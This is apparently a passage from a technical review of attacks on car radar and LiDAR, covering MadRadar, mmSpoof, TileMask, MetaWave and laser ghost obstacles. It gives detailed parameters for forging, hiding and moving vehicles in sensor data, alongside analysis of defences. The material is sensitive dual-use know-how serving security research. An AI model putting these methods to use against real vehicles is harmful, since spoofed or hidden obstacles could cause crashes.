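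In the MadRadar scenario, the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a rear-facing radar, listens to the first two chirps of a frame and transmits false echoes during the rest. In one test the false car braked at 10 metres per second squared, and the measured distance fell from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds, as it would for a real car braking that hard. In another, the car ahead seemed to accelerate away, which might lead the victim's car to speed up. The researchers ran each test 15 times, and the measurements stayed close to the intended curves. But the signals travelled between two radios through 15-metre cables at 1 GHz, not over the air. The attacker also knew all the radar's settings and the true distance and speed of the victim's car.

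Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, spoofed a 77 GHz radar over the air, using two identical automotive-grade radars 4 metres apart. The attacking radar had the same start frequency, bandwidth and chirp duration as the victim. They first synchronised the two radars by cable and found that even identical devices' clocks drift apart. In the wireless version, they abandoned synchronisation and had the attacker send chirps at shorter intervals than the victim, so that some arrived while the victim was listening. The delay of these chirps kept changing, which made the ghost move. With two transmitting antennas, they produced two ghosts at the same distance but at different angles, which depended on the position of the antennas.

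This gave the attacker limited control over speed. Ordean and Garcia report that their ghosts approached at about 0.016 metres a second, which they also give as 0.5 kilometres an hour. The two figures differ by a factor of about nine, but both are slower than walking pace.

Sources disagree about how hard it is to learn a radar's settings in advance. Ordean and Garcia consider it a one-off effort, since manuals and promotional material give many of the values and different radars share them. But according to Duke's press release, Kingery (2024), *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, even two cars of the same model are unlikely to use exactly the same settings. Both could be true, because a radar may keep its published bandwidth and still vary its timing slightly. The disagreement doesn't matter to an attacker who can measure the settings on the spot.

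### Estimating the settings and predicting the next frame

MadRadar detects the start of a frame from a rise in received power. It records the beginning of the frame and converts it into a spectrogram, a plot of frequency against time, in which each chirp appears as a slanted line. Software fits a straight line to each chirp. The line's steepness gives the chirp slope, and the spacing between lines gives the chirp period.

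The slope has to be very accurate. If the forged slope differs from the true slope S by ΔS, the tone in the victim's receiver drifts during the chirp, and the ghost spreads over a range of

(ΔS/S) · cT/2,

where T is the duration of the chirp. For a chirp of 20 microseconds, cT/2 is 3 kilometres. An error of 1 per cent would therefore spread the ghost over 30 metres and make it much fainter at any one distance. In the simulation, MadRadar's average error was 0.025 per cent, which corresponds to about 75 centimetres.

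A frame contains up to 256 chirps, so averaging quickly improves the estimates of the slope and chirp period. The frame period is harder to estimate because each frame has only one start. MadRadar builds an artificial chirp from its estimates and uses it as a matched filter to find the exact start in the recorded signal. Hunt and colleagues credit mmSpoof, a reflecting device from 2023, with estimating an unknown radar's slope and chirp period before they did. They add an estimate of the frame period and a prediction of when the next frame will begin.

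MadRadar reports that six frames are enough, which takes about 0.2 seconds at the simulated rate of 33 frames a second. But the attacker still has to know the victim's position and speed and, to hide a car, that car's position and speed as well.

### Adding, hiding and moving a car

To add a phantom car, MadRadar transmits chirps with the estimated slope, a chosen delay and a phase that advances steadily from chirp to chirp. It also adjusts the signal's strength so that the return grows stronger as the phantom car approaches.

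For the radar to track the ghost, the ghost's position has to keep changing at the speed its Doppler shift indicates, and small timing errors can cause a mismatch. At 33 frames a second, a car approaching at 10 metres a second comes 30 centimetres closer with each frame. If the attacker's timing slipped by one nanosecond per frame, the ghost would move another 15 centimetres per frame. Its position would then change by 15 metres a second while its Doppler shift indicated 10. A constant timing error does less harm because the ghost still moves at the right speed, though it appears at the wrong distance.

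To hide a car, MadRadar exploits the CFAR detector's dependence on neighbouring cells. It forges a return at the real car's distance and speed, then deliberately makes the slope slightly wrong, which spreads the return over an extra 1 to 3 metres. It also changes the phase unevenly, which spreads the return over several speeds. Together, these changes create a patch of clutter around the real car.

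The detector described earlier, with sixteen neighbouring cells and one false alarm in a million tests, requires a cell to have about 22 times the average power of its neighbours. Suppose a car's return is 100 times stronger than the noise, and clutter adds 20 times the noise power to every cell in the area. The neighbours then average 21 times the noise power, which raises the threshold to about 460. The car's cell contains only about 120, so it fails the test. The clutter is even, so its other cells fail too, and the radar reports nothing there.

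A person looking at the range-Doppler map would easily notice the patch, but car radars usually pass on only what the CFAR detector has found. Hunt and colleagues argue that checking the overall noise level would not help, because the clutter covers so little of the map. They suggest that a neural network could learn to recognise such patches, but it would need a lot of computation, and they know of no commercial radar that uses one for this.

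Ordean and Garcia removed real objects from a radar's view in 2022 by raising the noise that the CFAR detector measures and adding stronger ghosts. Hunt and colleagues do not cite that work and present their own attack as the first to do this. MadRadar's advance is hiding one chosen car without affecting the rest of the scene.

Ordean and Garcia also tried an ordered-statistic CFAR detector, which is harder to fool. It sorts the neighbouring cells by strength and uses the strength of one of them, in their case the 60th of 80, as its measure of the noise, so up to twenty strong neighbours make little difference. This detector still found a corner reflector, a metal shape that returns radar waves very strongly, after the averaging detector had lost every real object. Hunt and colleagues tested only the averaging type, which they describe as more common, but they expect their method to work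 on the ordered-statistic type too.

Distance also limits the attack. In the simulation, with the attacker 75 metres from the victim, hiding worked well only for cars more than about 25 metres away, because the real echo from a closer car was stronger than the attacker's signal. A hidden car would therefore reappear at about 25 metres, but at a closing speed of 30 metres a second that leaves less than a second to brake.

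To move a car, MadRadar hides it and adds a ghost somewhere else at the same time.

### How accurate the false cars were

The numbers most often quoted for MadRadar come from the simulation. The ghost errors in its column below are for a short-range radar.

| | Simulation, 77 GHz | Prototype, 1.5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Chirp slope, mean error | 0.010 MHz/µs | 0.0025 MHz/µs |
| Chirp slope, mean relative error | 0.025% | 0.066% |
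| Chirp period, mean error | 0.14 ns | 18.95 ns |
| Ghost's distance, mean error | 4.29 m | 7.53 m |
| Ghost's distance, 90% within | 1.09 m | 9.67 m |
| Ghost's speed, mean error | 1.5 m/s | 1.42 m/s |
| Ghost's speed, 90% within | 0.12 m/s | 1.80 m/s |

The mean distance error in the simulation was oddly large, at four times the error that 90 per cent of ghosts stayed within. Hunt and colleagues explain that fewer than 5 per cent of the trials had much larger errors than the rest. To raise the mean that far, the ghosts in those trials must have missed by about 60 metres on average. The statistics cover only the attacks that the researchers counted as successful.

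The claimed success rate of over 95 per cent also needs qualifying. It appears in the paper's introduction and conclusion, but in the simulation of false cars, just over 90 per cent of 500 attack frames succeeded. Those attacks followed five frames of listening instead of six. The higher figure may refer to timing, since in 95 per cent of the simulated cases MadRadar predicted the next frame accurately enough to place a ghost to within 2 metres.

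The simulated short-range radar is also hard to reconcile with real receivers. Its chirps climb by 188 MHz per microsecond. An object at distance d produces a tone of frequency f = 2Sd/c, where S is the chirp slope and c is the speed of light, so ghosts at the tested distances of 50 to 100 metres would produce tones between 63 and 125 MHz. Modern car radars have a limit of 10 to 20 MHz. With a 20 MHz filter, this radar would detect nothing beyond 16 metres, real or forged. MadRadar also simulated a long-range radar with a slope of 48 MHz per microsecond, for which the tones would be 16 to 32 MHz, closer to the range of real equipment. In that simulation, 90 per cent of the ghosts were within 1.28 metres of the intended distance, so the accuracy of about a metre doesn't depend entirely on the unrealistic case.

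The prototype's larger errors are mostly due to its hardware. Its 25 MHz bandwidth gives range cells of about 6 metres, and it could time its signals only in steps of 40 nanoseconds, also equivalent to 6 metres. An error of 9.67 metres is therefore less than two cells. When Hunt and colleagues simulated the same 100 trials, the distance errors were slightly larger than those measured and the speed errors were smaller. They attribute the larger measured speed errors to phase noise, small random variations in the radio's oscillator. The good match in distance is a reason to trust the simulation, although it was tested only at 1.5 GHz.

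### Tests on the road

On the project page *A common FMCW signal processing pipeline*, the researchers report more than 600 experiments and eight case studies with the prototype. In one, the radar and the attacker stood 15 metres apart while a vehicle drove away at about 9 metres a second. The radar lost the vehicle, then 50 metres away, as soon as the attack began. In another, the radar registered that the departing vehicle had turned round and was approaching.

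The most demanding test used two moving cars. The attacker's car drove ahead at 13 metres a second with MadRadar in the boot, and the car with the radar followed at 4.5 metres a second. MadRadar hid the attacker's car from the radar and replaced it with a ghost that approached at 12 metres a second. When the attack stopped, the radar detected the real car again.

The paper does not support a claim that Kingery attributes to the researchers, that they carried out every demonstration on "real-world radar systems in actual cars moving at roadway speeds". The team built the victim radar from a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer. Of the main case studies, only the one just described involved two moving cars, and the slower one drove at 16 kilometres an hour. The attack ran in real time, but the researchers recorded the victim radar's signals and processed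 them afterwards, so no car could have braked or swerved in response.

In over-the-air tests, MadRadar passed the first two of the four stages of a deception, in which the receiver accepts the signal and the detector reports an object. The radar's software ended with clustering, so it had no tracker that could reject an inconsistent ghost and no neural network to classify it. The attacker also had to be in the same direction as the intended ghost, because MadRadar does not forge angles. The researchers did not include cameras or LiDAR in the tests, and they note that these sensors might expose the deception.

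A neural network might be harder to fool than the clustering software. A modern car radar can divide a car 4.5 metres long into dozens of range cells, with separate reflections from the body and the wheels. MadRadar sends one copy of the chirp for each ghost, which produces a single, slightly spread-out reflecting point. A network trained on real cars might not detect that point as a car. Sending several copies with slightly different delays, as in Boeing's decoy patent, could imitate a car's length but would require more accurate timing than the prototype had. Other researchers have attacked radar object detection with reflectors instead of transmitters. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) cites one such attack, TileMask, from 2023.

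### What would change at 77 GHz

The prototype's low frequency makes some parts of the attack easier. The wavelength is 20 centimetres at 1.5 GHz and 3.9 millimetres at 77 GHz, so a moving car changes the phase much less at the lower frequency. To still measure speed well enough, Hunt and colleagues used chirps of about 500 microseconds, compared with 21 to 24 microseconds for their simulated car radars. The longer chirps had a correspondingly gentle slope of 0.05 MHz per microsecond.

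With such a gentle slope, a forged chirp that arrives several microseconds late still passes the receiver's filter and appears as a ghost in the wrong place. At 48 MHz per microsecond, a 20 MHz filter removes any chirp more than about 0.4 microseconds late, so the same delay would make the attack fail completely. Phase noise also usually increases with frequency, which would make the ghost's speed harder to control.

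A full-scale attacker, however, would have faster electronics and could time its signals far more precisely than in 40-nanosecond steps. Hunt and colleagues estimate that the equipment to convert signals to and from 77 GHz costs tens of thousands of dollars, and recording the full 4 GHz bandwidth takes at least four billion samples a second. They left a full-scale system to future work.

Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, propose a cheaper way to learn the target radar's settings, using an ordinary car radar as the receiver. Such a radar can only receive a narrow band at any moment, so it compares the incoming signal with a constant tone, and each chirp registers briefly as it crosses the tone's frequency. Repeating this with other tones gives a series of points along the chirp, and a line through them gives its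 slope. In a simulation at 76 GHz, with two radars 50 metres apart, the attacker refined its estimates until half of the received power lay within about half a metre of range. The paper does not simulate the spoofing itself.

They also list quantities an attacker needs beyond the slope and timing that Hunt and colleagues describe estimating, such as each chirp's start frequency. At a slope of 50 MHz per microsecond, a 1 MHz error in the start frequency moves the ghost by 3 metres. Some radars also change the phase of their chirps according to a code, to distinguish signals from several transmitting antennas. If the attacker doesn't reproduce the code, the ghost would spread over many speeds.

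According to Han and colleagues, a separate attack called mmSpoof forged ghosts on commercial car radars from more than 100 metres away, without information about the radars' settings. This doesn't confirm MadRadar's method of hiding cars, because mmSpoof reflects the radar's own signal and doesn't need to generate a chirp.

### When the radar varies its timing

MadRadar has to predict when the victim radar's next frame will start, so slightly randomizing each frame's start time can protect the radar. Hunt and colleagues tested this defence with their prototype. Their paper implies a typical variation of 1 microsecond, while their web page *jamming case studies* gives 0.3 microseconds. These correspond to range errors of about 150 and 45 metres, and either would prevent an attacker from placing a false target precisely.

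Most of the attacks failed, with only three attack frames succeeding. The ghost changed position from frame to frame and was missing from some of them, and the radar kept detecting the real vehicle. When a statistical test detects the random timing, MadRadar falls back on spreading its clutter over about 1,000 metres of range and 200 metres a second of speed, which works without the exact start time of the frame. With this fallback, the radar lost the vehicle again.

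The fallback is jamming, which loses much of the original attack's danger because the attacker can no longer place a false car or choose which real one to hide. Widespread clutter is also easier to notice than a small patch. David Hunt says in the press release that if an attacker flooded a radar's whole field of vision, "it'd immediately know something was wrong". A car that detects the jamming can warn the driver or slow down, though the radar in the test had no such alarm.

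In 2023, Hunt and colleagues knew of no commercial radar at these frequencies that could randomise its settings in this way. Changing only the start of each frame might not be enough, because the chirps within a frame would still follow a regular pattern. An attacker could listen to the first few and forge the rest, as in Komissarov and Wool's design. Randomising each chirp would prevent this. Ordean and Garcia favour varying the start frequency, since changing the bandwidth or duration would affect measurement quality. However, varying the start frequency requires extra hardware, and the published evidence they found for it came from simulations. Komissarov and Wool also suggest a simpler check, which is to look for a few weak echoes followed by much stronger ones. This pattern appears when an attacker spends the first chirps of a frame listening, although changing weather or reception could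 produce a similar one.

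## A reflecting device that shifts frequency, and radars that test their own echoes

A radar that starts its frames at unpredictable moments defeats MadRadar, because MadRadar has to generate its false chirps in advance. mmSpoof, a device from the University of California San Diego and Northeastern University, instead shifts the frequency of the radar's own chirp slightly and sends it straight back, which makes the radar report a wrong distance. In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested the device outdoors on a 24 GHz radar and typically came within 3 per cent of the false distances and speeds they intended.

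Other researchers have altered radar echoes without electronics, by attaching shaped or coated surfaces to cars and other objects. Randomising the start of a frame stops neither method, so a radar needs other ways to test its echoes.

### Changing the distance by changing the frequency

An object at distance d produces a tone of 2Sd/c, where S is the chirp slope, and an FMCW radar attributes the whole tone to travel time. If a device lowers the echo's frequency by Δf, the tone rises by Δf and the object seems to be farther away by

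Δd = cΔf/2S.

At a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, a shift of 2 MHz changes the apparent distance by 10 metres. Lowering the echo's frequency adds 10 metres, and raising it takes 10 metres off. (The introduction to the mmSpoof paper gives the directions in this way, but its equations use the opposite sign.)

Raising the echo's frequency avoids the need to predict the victim's chirps, as MadRadar had to. Suppose again that the attacker drives 60 metres ahead of the victim and wants a phantom car at 40 metres. At this slope, an echo from 60 metres produces a 12 MHz tone and one from 40 metres an 8 MHz tone, so the device has to raise the echo by 4 MHz. Because the chirp climbs 30 MHz per microsecond, raising it by 4 MHz makes it look like a chirp that started 133 nanoseconds earlier. An attacker who generates chirps has to gain those 133 nanoseconds by prediction.

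The device has two antenna arrays. One receives the chirp and converts it to a lower frequency, and the other converts it back up and transmits it. The two conversions change the frequency by slightly different amounts, and the difference is the shift. Because the device also amplifies the signal, it is a repeater, although its designers call it a reflect array.

The attacker still has to measure the slope to know which frequency shift produces which distance, but the measurement can be much less precise than MadRadar's. If the attacker generates a 20-microsecond chirp, a 1 per cent error in the slope spreads the ghost over 30 metres. A reflected chirp already has the right slope, so the same error only makes a 10-metre displacement wrong by 10 centimetres.

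### Forging speed with the same shift

The shift also changes the apparent speed, because the radar measures speed from the change in phase between one chirp and the next. If the chirps start a time T apart, the shift adds Δf·T turns of phase between them. The radar can't detect whole turns, so it registers only the leftover fraction.

If chirps are 20 microseconds apart, a shift of 2 MHz adds exactly 40 turns, and the apparent speed stays the same. A shift of 2.025 MHz adds 40½ turns. This moves the object only another 12.5 centimetres, but for a 77 GHz radar the extra half turn changes the apparent speed by about 49 metres a second. An attacker who chose the shift only to set the distance would therefore produce a car with a random and often absurd speed. According to Vennam and colleagues, a frequency-shifting device that Prateek Nallabolu and Changzhi Li built in 2021 had this defect.

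mmSpoof avoids it by choosing the shift in two parts. The large part is a multiple of 1/T, which leaves the speed alone. In the example 1/T is 50 kHz, so the attacker can set the distance in steps of 25 centimetres. The small part, δ, then changes the speed by λδ/2, where λ is the wavelength. An extra 1 kHz adds about 2 metres a second and moves the object by 5 millimetres. One frequency thus controls both quantities, and the device doesn't need to know when any chirp begins.

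The attacker needs an accurate value for T because the error grows with the number of turns. If the estimate were wrong by 0.02 per cent, 40 turns would leave an error of 0.008 of a turn, or about 0.8 metres a second. Vennam and colleagues tested their estimates in 100 experiments, at distances from 5 to 100 metres and with three radar settings. The median error was below 0.02 per cent for the chirp period and below 0.05 per cent for the slope.

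### Outdoor tests at 24 GHz

The victim was a single commercial 24 GHz radar, which the team configured and, for some tests, mounted on a car. It sent a chirp every 250 microseconds, with a slope of about 2 MHz per microsecond. At that slope, a displacement of 30 metres requires a frequency shift of about 390 kHz, compared with 6 MHz at a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond.

In the stationary tests, the radar was 30 to 100 metres from the device. At 30 metres, the team made the apparent distance shrink while the apparent speed stayed at zero, then changed the speed while the distance stayed the same. These two tests showed that the team could control each quantity separately, but a tracker could reject both false targets because the change in distance doesn't match the Doppler shift. In a third test, the team changed distance and speed together, as if the car ahead were suddenly getting closer.

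The ghost's signal also has to grow stronger as the ghost approaches. By the fourth-power law, a car that seems to move from 35 metres to 5 metres away should return about 2,400 times as much power, an increase of 34 decibels. Each of the device's two arrays can vary its amplification by more than 30 decibels. The team used this to make a car standing at 35 metres appear at 25, 15 and 5 metres, with a stronger signal each time.

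In the test with a moving car, the radar was mounted on a Toyota and the device stood on a tripod. A LiDAR beside the device recorded the true distance and speed. The team added 30 metres to the distance and 2 metres a second to the speed. Over more than 400 measurements, the median error was 1.8 per cent for distance, or 54 centimetres on a displacement of 30 metres, and 2.7 per cent for speed. The largest distance error was about 7 per cent, and a few speed errors reached 10 per cent.

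These results are closer to a real attack than MadRadar's, since the signals travelled over the air at a frequency that car radars have used. But the attacker's car never moved while the victim's did, and the tests measured the radar's distance and speed readings, not whether a car would brake. The device also can't forge direction. Its signal was much stronger than the echo from the car carrying it but didn't remove that echo, so a radar that reports every peak should list two objects in the same direction, the ghost and the real car.

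### Surfaces that hide a car from a neural network

Passive surfaces are better suited to hiding objects than to creating false ones. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) hid a parked car from RODNet, a neural network that detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians in radar data. RODNet's input is a map of signal strength by distance and direction, straight from the Fourier transforms, rather than a point cloud, so the attacker has no CFAR threshold to get past. The network recognises a car by its pattern of strong and weak reflections, and TileMask changes that pattern.

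The attacker sticks small panels of metal tiles to the back of the car. Each tile reflects most strongly in one direction, and the return weakens as the tile tilts away from the radar. A computer chooses the number, size and position of the panels and the tilt of every tile by minimising

M(X′) + α·(total area) + β·(average tilt).

M(X′) is the network's confidence that a car is present, given the simulated radar map X′. The other two terms, with weights α and β, keep the panels small and flat. The computer adds up the results for many distances, angles and backgrounds, and for small errors in placing the panels. Expectation over transformation applies the same idea to photographs. The computer also calculates how much each tile affects the network's confidence and removes those with little effect.

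The researchers drove a car with a 77 GHz radar towards a Honda from 20 metres to 2 metres, ten times in each of four places not used to compute the panels' pattern. Without panels, RODNet detected the Honda in 95 per cent of 2,243 frames. With two panels, which covered 0.06 square metres in total and looked like a pizza advertisement, it detected the Honda in 7 per cent of 2,316 frames. It never detected the car beyond 8 metres, and at closer range it detected it in one frame in five. Panels hidden in a backpack cut detection of a pedestrian from 89 to 5 per cent. Two metal boards at random angles, with twice the area, had almost no effect, so the computed pattern is what fooled the network.

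This was a white-box attack, but Zhu and colleagues also tested the panels on networks that the panels were not computed for. The table gives the share of frames in which each network missed the car.

| Network | Panels computed for this network | Panels computed for RODNet | After defensive retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RODNet | 93% | – | 34% |
| RODNet-hgwi | 87% | 65% | 30% |
| RODCSN | 85% | 50% | 35% |
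| SENet | 95% | 72% | 46% |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the results for the other three networks come from the road or from simulation. The transfer rates are lower, but an outsider could still hide the car in at least half of the frames. The panels also worked on other vehicles of similar shape. The Honda's panels hid a Nissan saloon on the road in 88 per cent of frames, but in simulation they hid an SUV in only 38 per cent.

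To retrain the network, Zhu and colleagues randomly varied the echoes from the parts of the car it relied on most, so that it had to learn from the rest of the car as well. In simulation, this cut the attack's success against RODNet from 92 to 34 per cent. The defence changes the learned model but not the radar signal.

Zhu and colleagues also compared TileMask with Nallabolu and Li's frequency-shifting method. When they added that method's signal to the radar data by computer, RODNet missed the real car in only 15 per cent of frames. They conclude that learned detectors resist spoofing better than conventional processing. That may be true of attacks meant to hide a car, because a ghost next to the car leaves the car's own pattern intact. But the comparison measured how often the real car disappeared, not how often the network would have reported a ghost.

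In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used passive tags to add, move and hide objects on radar. Some tags absorb radar waves, some reflect them strongly and some change their polarisation, the direction in which the wave oscillates. The absorbing material weakens an echo by 20 decibels, a factor of 100 in power. By the fourth-power law, that cuts the distance at which a radar can detect the object to about a third. The material works at 18 to 40 GHz, however, and most newer car radars work at 77 GHz.

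The team tested the tags on a 24 GHz radar in 20 places, usually with the object only 4 metres away. The attack succeeded at the first attempt in 97 per cent of trials against distance, 96 per cent against angle and 91 per cent against speed. A distance attack counted as a success if it hid an object, created one or caused an error of more than 0.9 metres, and an angle attack if it caused an error of more than 10 degrees. A speed attack needed an error of more than 0.19 metres a second, which would hardly matter on a road, although the median error was 2.5 metres a second. The tests involved no neural network, and the tags altered the radar measurement itself. When the team placed the tags by judgement instead of by simulation, fewer than 5 per cent of the attacks on distance and angle succeeded.

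A reflecting tag is a real object, and the radar measures a real echo from it. The error is in how the radar or its user interprets the object, as with the MALD. Tests that check whether an echo came from the radar's own signal can't expose such a tag.

### Listening for echoes during a silence

PyCRA, a method that Yasser Shoukry and colleagues published in 2015, detects forged signals by having the sensor stop transmitting at random moments while it keeps listening. Genuine echoes die away, so any strong signal that remains must come from another transmitter. Shoukry's team tested PyCRA on magnetic wheel-speed sensors and RFID tags, so its detection rate on a car radar remains an open question.

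The principle also applies to radar. If a radar left out 16 of the 256 chirps in a frame at random, an attacker who transmitted by prediction, as MadRadar does, would send 16 false chirps while the radar was silent. To avoid this, the attacker would have to notice each pause and stop in time. An attacker 60 metres away learns of the pause after 200 nanoseconds, and the last false signal takes another 200 nanoseconds to reach the radar. A real echo from 90 metres would continue for 600 nanoseconds after the radar stopped, so an attacker imitating a car at that distance has 200 nanoseconds to react. An echo from 40 metres would end after 267 nanoseconds, too early for any attacker at 60 metres to match.

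The silent chirps would reduce the radar's signal energy by about 6 per cent, or 0.3 decibels. False alarms are probably a bigger problem on a busy road, since other cars' radars also transmit during the silence.

mmSpoof passes this test in its usual form. When the radar stops, the device has nothing to send back. In principle a ghost at 40 metres would still give itself away by lasting 133 nanoseconds too long, but the radar would have to find that brief remainder among the echoes of real objects farther off. A metal panel passes the test completely, because its echo ends exactly when it should.

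### Changing the chirp at random

A radar can also make its chirps unpredictable. An attacker who generates false chirps then has to know each real chirp's slope, start time and start frequency before it arrives, at least if the phantom is to appear closer to the radar than the attacker is. Measuring the previous chirp doesn't help if the radar changes the slope for the next one.

mmSpoof returns the current chirp, whatever its slope, timing or start frequency. Vennam and colleagues argue that it therefore also defeats BlueFMCW, a defence in which the radar changes frequency and phase at random. They report no test of this. They do concede that changing the slope for every chirp would defeat their device, and the formula for the false distance explains why. A shift of 2 MHz displaces the object by 15 metres at a slope of 20 MHz per microsecond, by 10 metres at 30 and by 7.5 metres at 40.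 The ghost jumps about from chirp to chirp while real objects stay where they are.

The radar can even use the jumps to find the attacker. Suppose a device at distance d raises the echo by Δf. At two slopes S₁ and S₂, the radar measures the tones

f₁ = 2S₁d/c − Δf
f₂ = 2S₂d/c − Δf.

Subtracting one from the other removes the shift and leaves

d = c(f₁ − f₂)/(2(S₁ − S₂)).

In the earlier example, the device was 60 metres away and raised the echo by 4 MHz. A chirp slope of 30 MHz per microsecond gives an 8 MHz tone and a ghost at 40 metres, while a slope of 20 MHz per microsecond gives a 4 MHz tone and a ghost at 30 metres. Dividing the 4 MHz difference between the tones by the 10 MHz per microsecond difference between the slopes gives the echo's delay, which corresponds to the attacker's true distance of 60 metres. With many objects in view, the radar would first have to work out which tones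 belong together. Nallabolu and Li proposed a defence based on mixed chirps in the same paper that presented their attack.

To keep the ghost steady, the attacker would have to measure each new slope within the first few microseconds of the chirp and adjust the frequency shift before the chirp ended. mmSpoof instead finds the slope from a spectrogram of the recorded signal and reuses it for later chirps.

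Random spacing between chirps should also disrupt the false speed. A 2 MHz shift completes a cycle every half microsecond, so varying the spacing by that much would scramble the ghost's phase and spread the ghost over all speeds. A real car approaching at 30 metres a second moves only 15 micrometres in that time, so its phase hardly changes. The attacker could restart the shift at the start of each chirp, but that would require the close synchronisation that mmSpoof is meant to avoid.

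A random start frequency may be more effective than Vennam and colleagues allow. The phase of a real echo depends on the start frequency f₀ and the distance, as 4πf₀d/c, so a radar that changes f₀ can calculate how the phase should change for an object at each distance. A device at 60 metres that imitates a car at 40 metres still produces the phase changes of an object at 60 metres. If f₀ changes by 10 MHz, the phase changes for those two distances differ by one and a third turns. A radar that corrects for its own frequency changes would still place the ghost at 40 metres, but the ghost's measured speed would be blurred. This follows from the equations for an ideal radar, and a practical one might be less sensitive.

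None of these changes stops a repeater that only delays the chirp. A delay of 67 nanoseconds adds 10 metres at any slope, and a small additional frequency shift adds a matching speed without any knowledge of the radar's timing. The resulting signal is identical to the echo of a more distant object. But a delay can only make the ghost appear farther away than the repeater. Randomising the slope therefore limits false targets to that region again, so an attacker ahead of the victim can no longer place a ghost in the dangerous position between the two cars.

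### What the defences cost

Vennam and colleagues expect that changing the slope for every chirp would make the radar's processing much more complex. It would also change the radar's maximum range. A receiver that filters out tones above 20 MHz can detect objects up to 150 metres away at a slope of 20 MHz per microsecond, but only up to 75 metres at 40 MHz per microsecond. If all chirps last equally long, the steeper ones also cover more bandwidth and divide the distance into finer cells. The radar would have to align the cells across chirps before it could compare phases and measure speed. Varying the spacing between chirps or their start frequency doesn't change the cell size, though the radar still has to correct its speed calculation.

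A second radar at a different frequency is a simpler check. Vennam and colleagues note that their 24 GHz device would not affect a 77 GHz radar on the same car. But plain metal reflects at both frequencies, and *mmVanish* uses passive tags to extend the hiding attack to several radars.

There is little evidence that manufacturers use such defences. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (Pham and Xiong, 2020) covered 184 papers and found no evidence that vehicles on the market could withstand some of the newest attacks. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against vehicle perception and still listed too little real-world testing among the main research gaps.

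A radar can also check whether an echo resembles a car, without changing its waveform. mmSpoof returns the signal from a single point, and Vennam and colleagues accept that a high-resolution imaging radar with advanced software could recognise that the ghost is not a real object. The physics-based check by Engert and colleagues might do the same, but it would not help against TileMask, because it examines the boxes that a network proposes and the network proposes no box for a hidden car.

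## Ghost vehicles made with laser pulses: attacks on LiDAR

A LiDAR measures distance by timing the echoes of short laser pulses. Anyone who shines well-timed pulses into it can add false points to its point cloud. In most self-driving systems, a neural network classifies which groups of points are vehicles. Such networks have classified 60 false points as a car, though a real car at the same distance would have returned about 2,000.

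Researchers have studied these attacks since 2015 and published many success rates. Several of the best-known rates combine two separate experiments. In one, researchers aimed a laser at a real sensor, and in the other, they used a computer to add the false points to a recorded street scene.

### How a pulse becomes a point

A LiDAR sensor fires a laser pulse in a known direction. When an echo arrives, the sensor places a point in that direction and calculates its distance from the delay, as a pulsed radar would. The Velodyne VLP-16, the usual test sensor, has 16 lasers at different vertical angles on a spinning head. It fires about 289,000 pulses a second, or 28,900 per turn at ten turns a second. It waits up to 667 nanoseconds for each echo, the time light takes to travel 100 metres and back.

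When a false pulse arrives determines the distance and direction of the false point. Delaying the pulse by a nanosecond moves the point 15 centimetres farther away. Delaying it until the next laser fires moves the point up or down, and delaying it until the next round of 16 firings moves it sideways. Unlike a radar ghost, a LiDAR ghost therefore doesn't have to lie exactly in the attacker's direction, but the attacker's light still has to enter the receiver.

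The first published attack, by Petit and colleagues in 2015, sent the LiDAR's own pulses back after a delay, so it could only create points farther away than the attacking device. To create a closer ghost, the attacker has to predict the pulses, as MadRadar does with chirps. Older LiDARs fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker with a light detector can find the sensor's place in the sequence and work out when the next pulses will come. Shin and colleagues did this in 2017, but they could place only ten points.

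### Sixty points that pass for a car

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make a false obstacle appear about 5 metres in front of a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their laser could add around 100 false points to the readings of a VLP-16 LiDAR sensor, 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees.

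In their first tests, the researchers replayed pulses from Shin's attack and from their own, moved the false points to 100 different angles around the car, and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each. The sensor registered these crude forgeries, but Apollo's network reported no obstacle in any of the tests.

They then computed the pattern as an adversarial example, by solving

minimise L(x ⊕ t′), with t′ limited to what the laser can produce.

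Here x is the network's input from the real scene, t′ is the contribution of the false points, and L is a score that falls as the network's confidence in an obstacle rises. The symbol ⊕ stands for merging the two inputs, which is more complicated than adding them because Apollo's network receives a grid seen from above rather than individual points. Each cell of the grid holds statistics such as the number of points, their mean height and the height of the tallest. If a cell contains three real points and one false one, the false point has a quarter of the weight in the mean height but may set the maximum by itself. Cao and colleagues had to write the merging as a differentiable function to follow its gradient.

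A gradient search alone produced an obstacle in only 30 per cent of cases, because it kept getting stuck on patterns that small changes couldn't improve. Starting the search from many different angles and distances raised the success rate to about 75 per cent.

The researchers fired laser pulses at a real sensor, but only indoors. They did the remaining tests by computer, merging the resulting points with LiDAR recordings from streets in Sunnyvale, California. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another waiting at a traffic light indefinitely. The attack was also a white-box one.

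A perfect network would have rejected these ghosts, because a real car 5 metres away with nothing in front of it returns more than 60 points. The attack therefore relied on the network misclassifying the forged points as a car.

### Why so few points were enough

A useful detector has to recognise cars from only a few LiDAR points. The number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points from 7 metres returns only about 60 from 40 metres. A nearby car may also return very few if a lorry hides most of it. The training data contain both distant and partly hidden cars.

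*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks of three different designs recognise the sparse pattern of points from a half-hidden car but don't check whether anything is hiding it. They reported such a car on an open road, with nothing in front of it.

This let the researchers attack without access to any network. They took a three-dimensional model of a car, calculated which points would remain visible if various obstacles hid the rest, and inserted those points 5 to 8 metres ahead of the victim. On about 15,000 samples based on KITTI, a public collection of recorded street scenes, 60 points fooled each of the three networks more than 80 per cent of the time. They also used Cao's method to compute 20 patterns that fooled a later Apollo network, but none of them fooled the other two networks.

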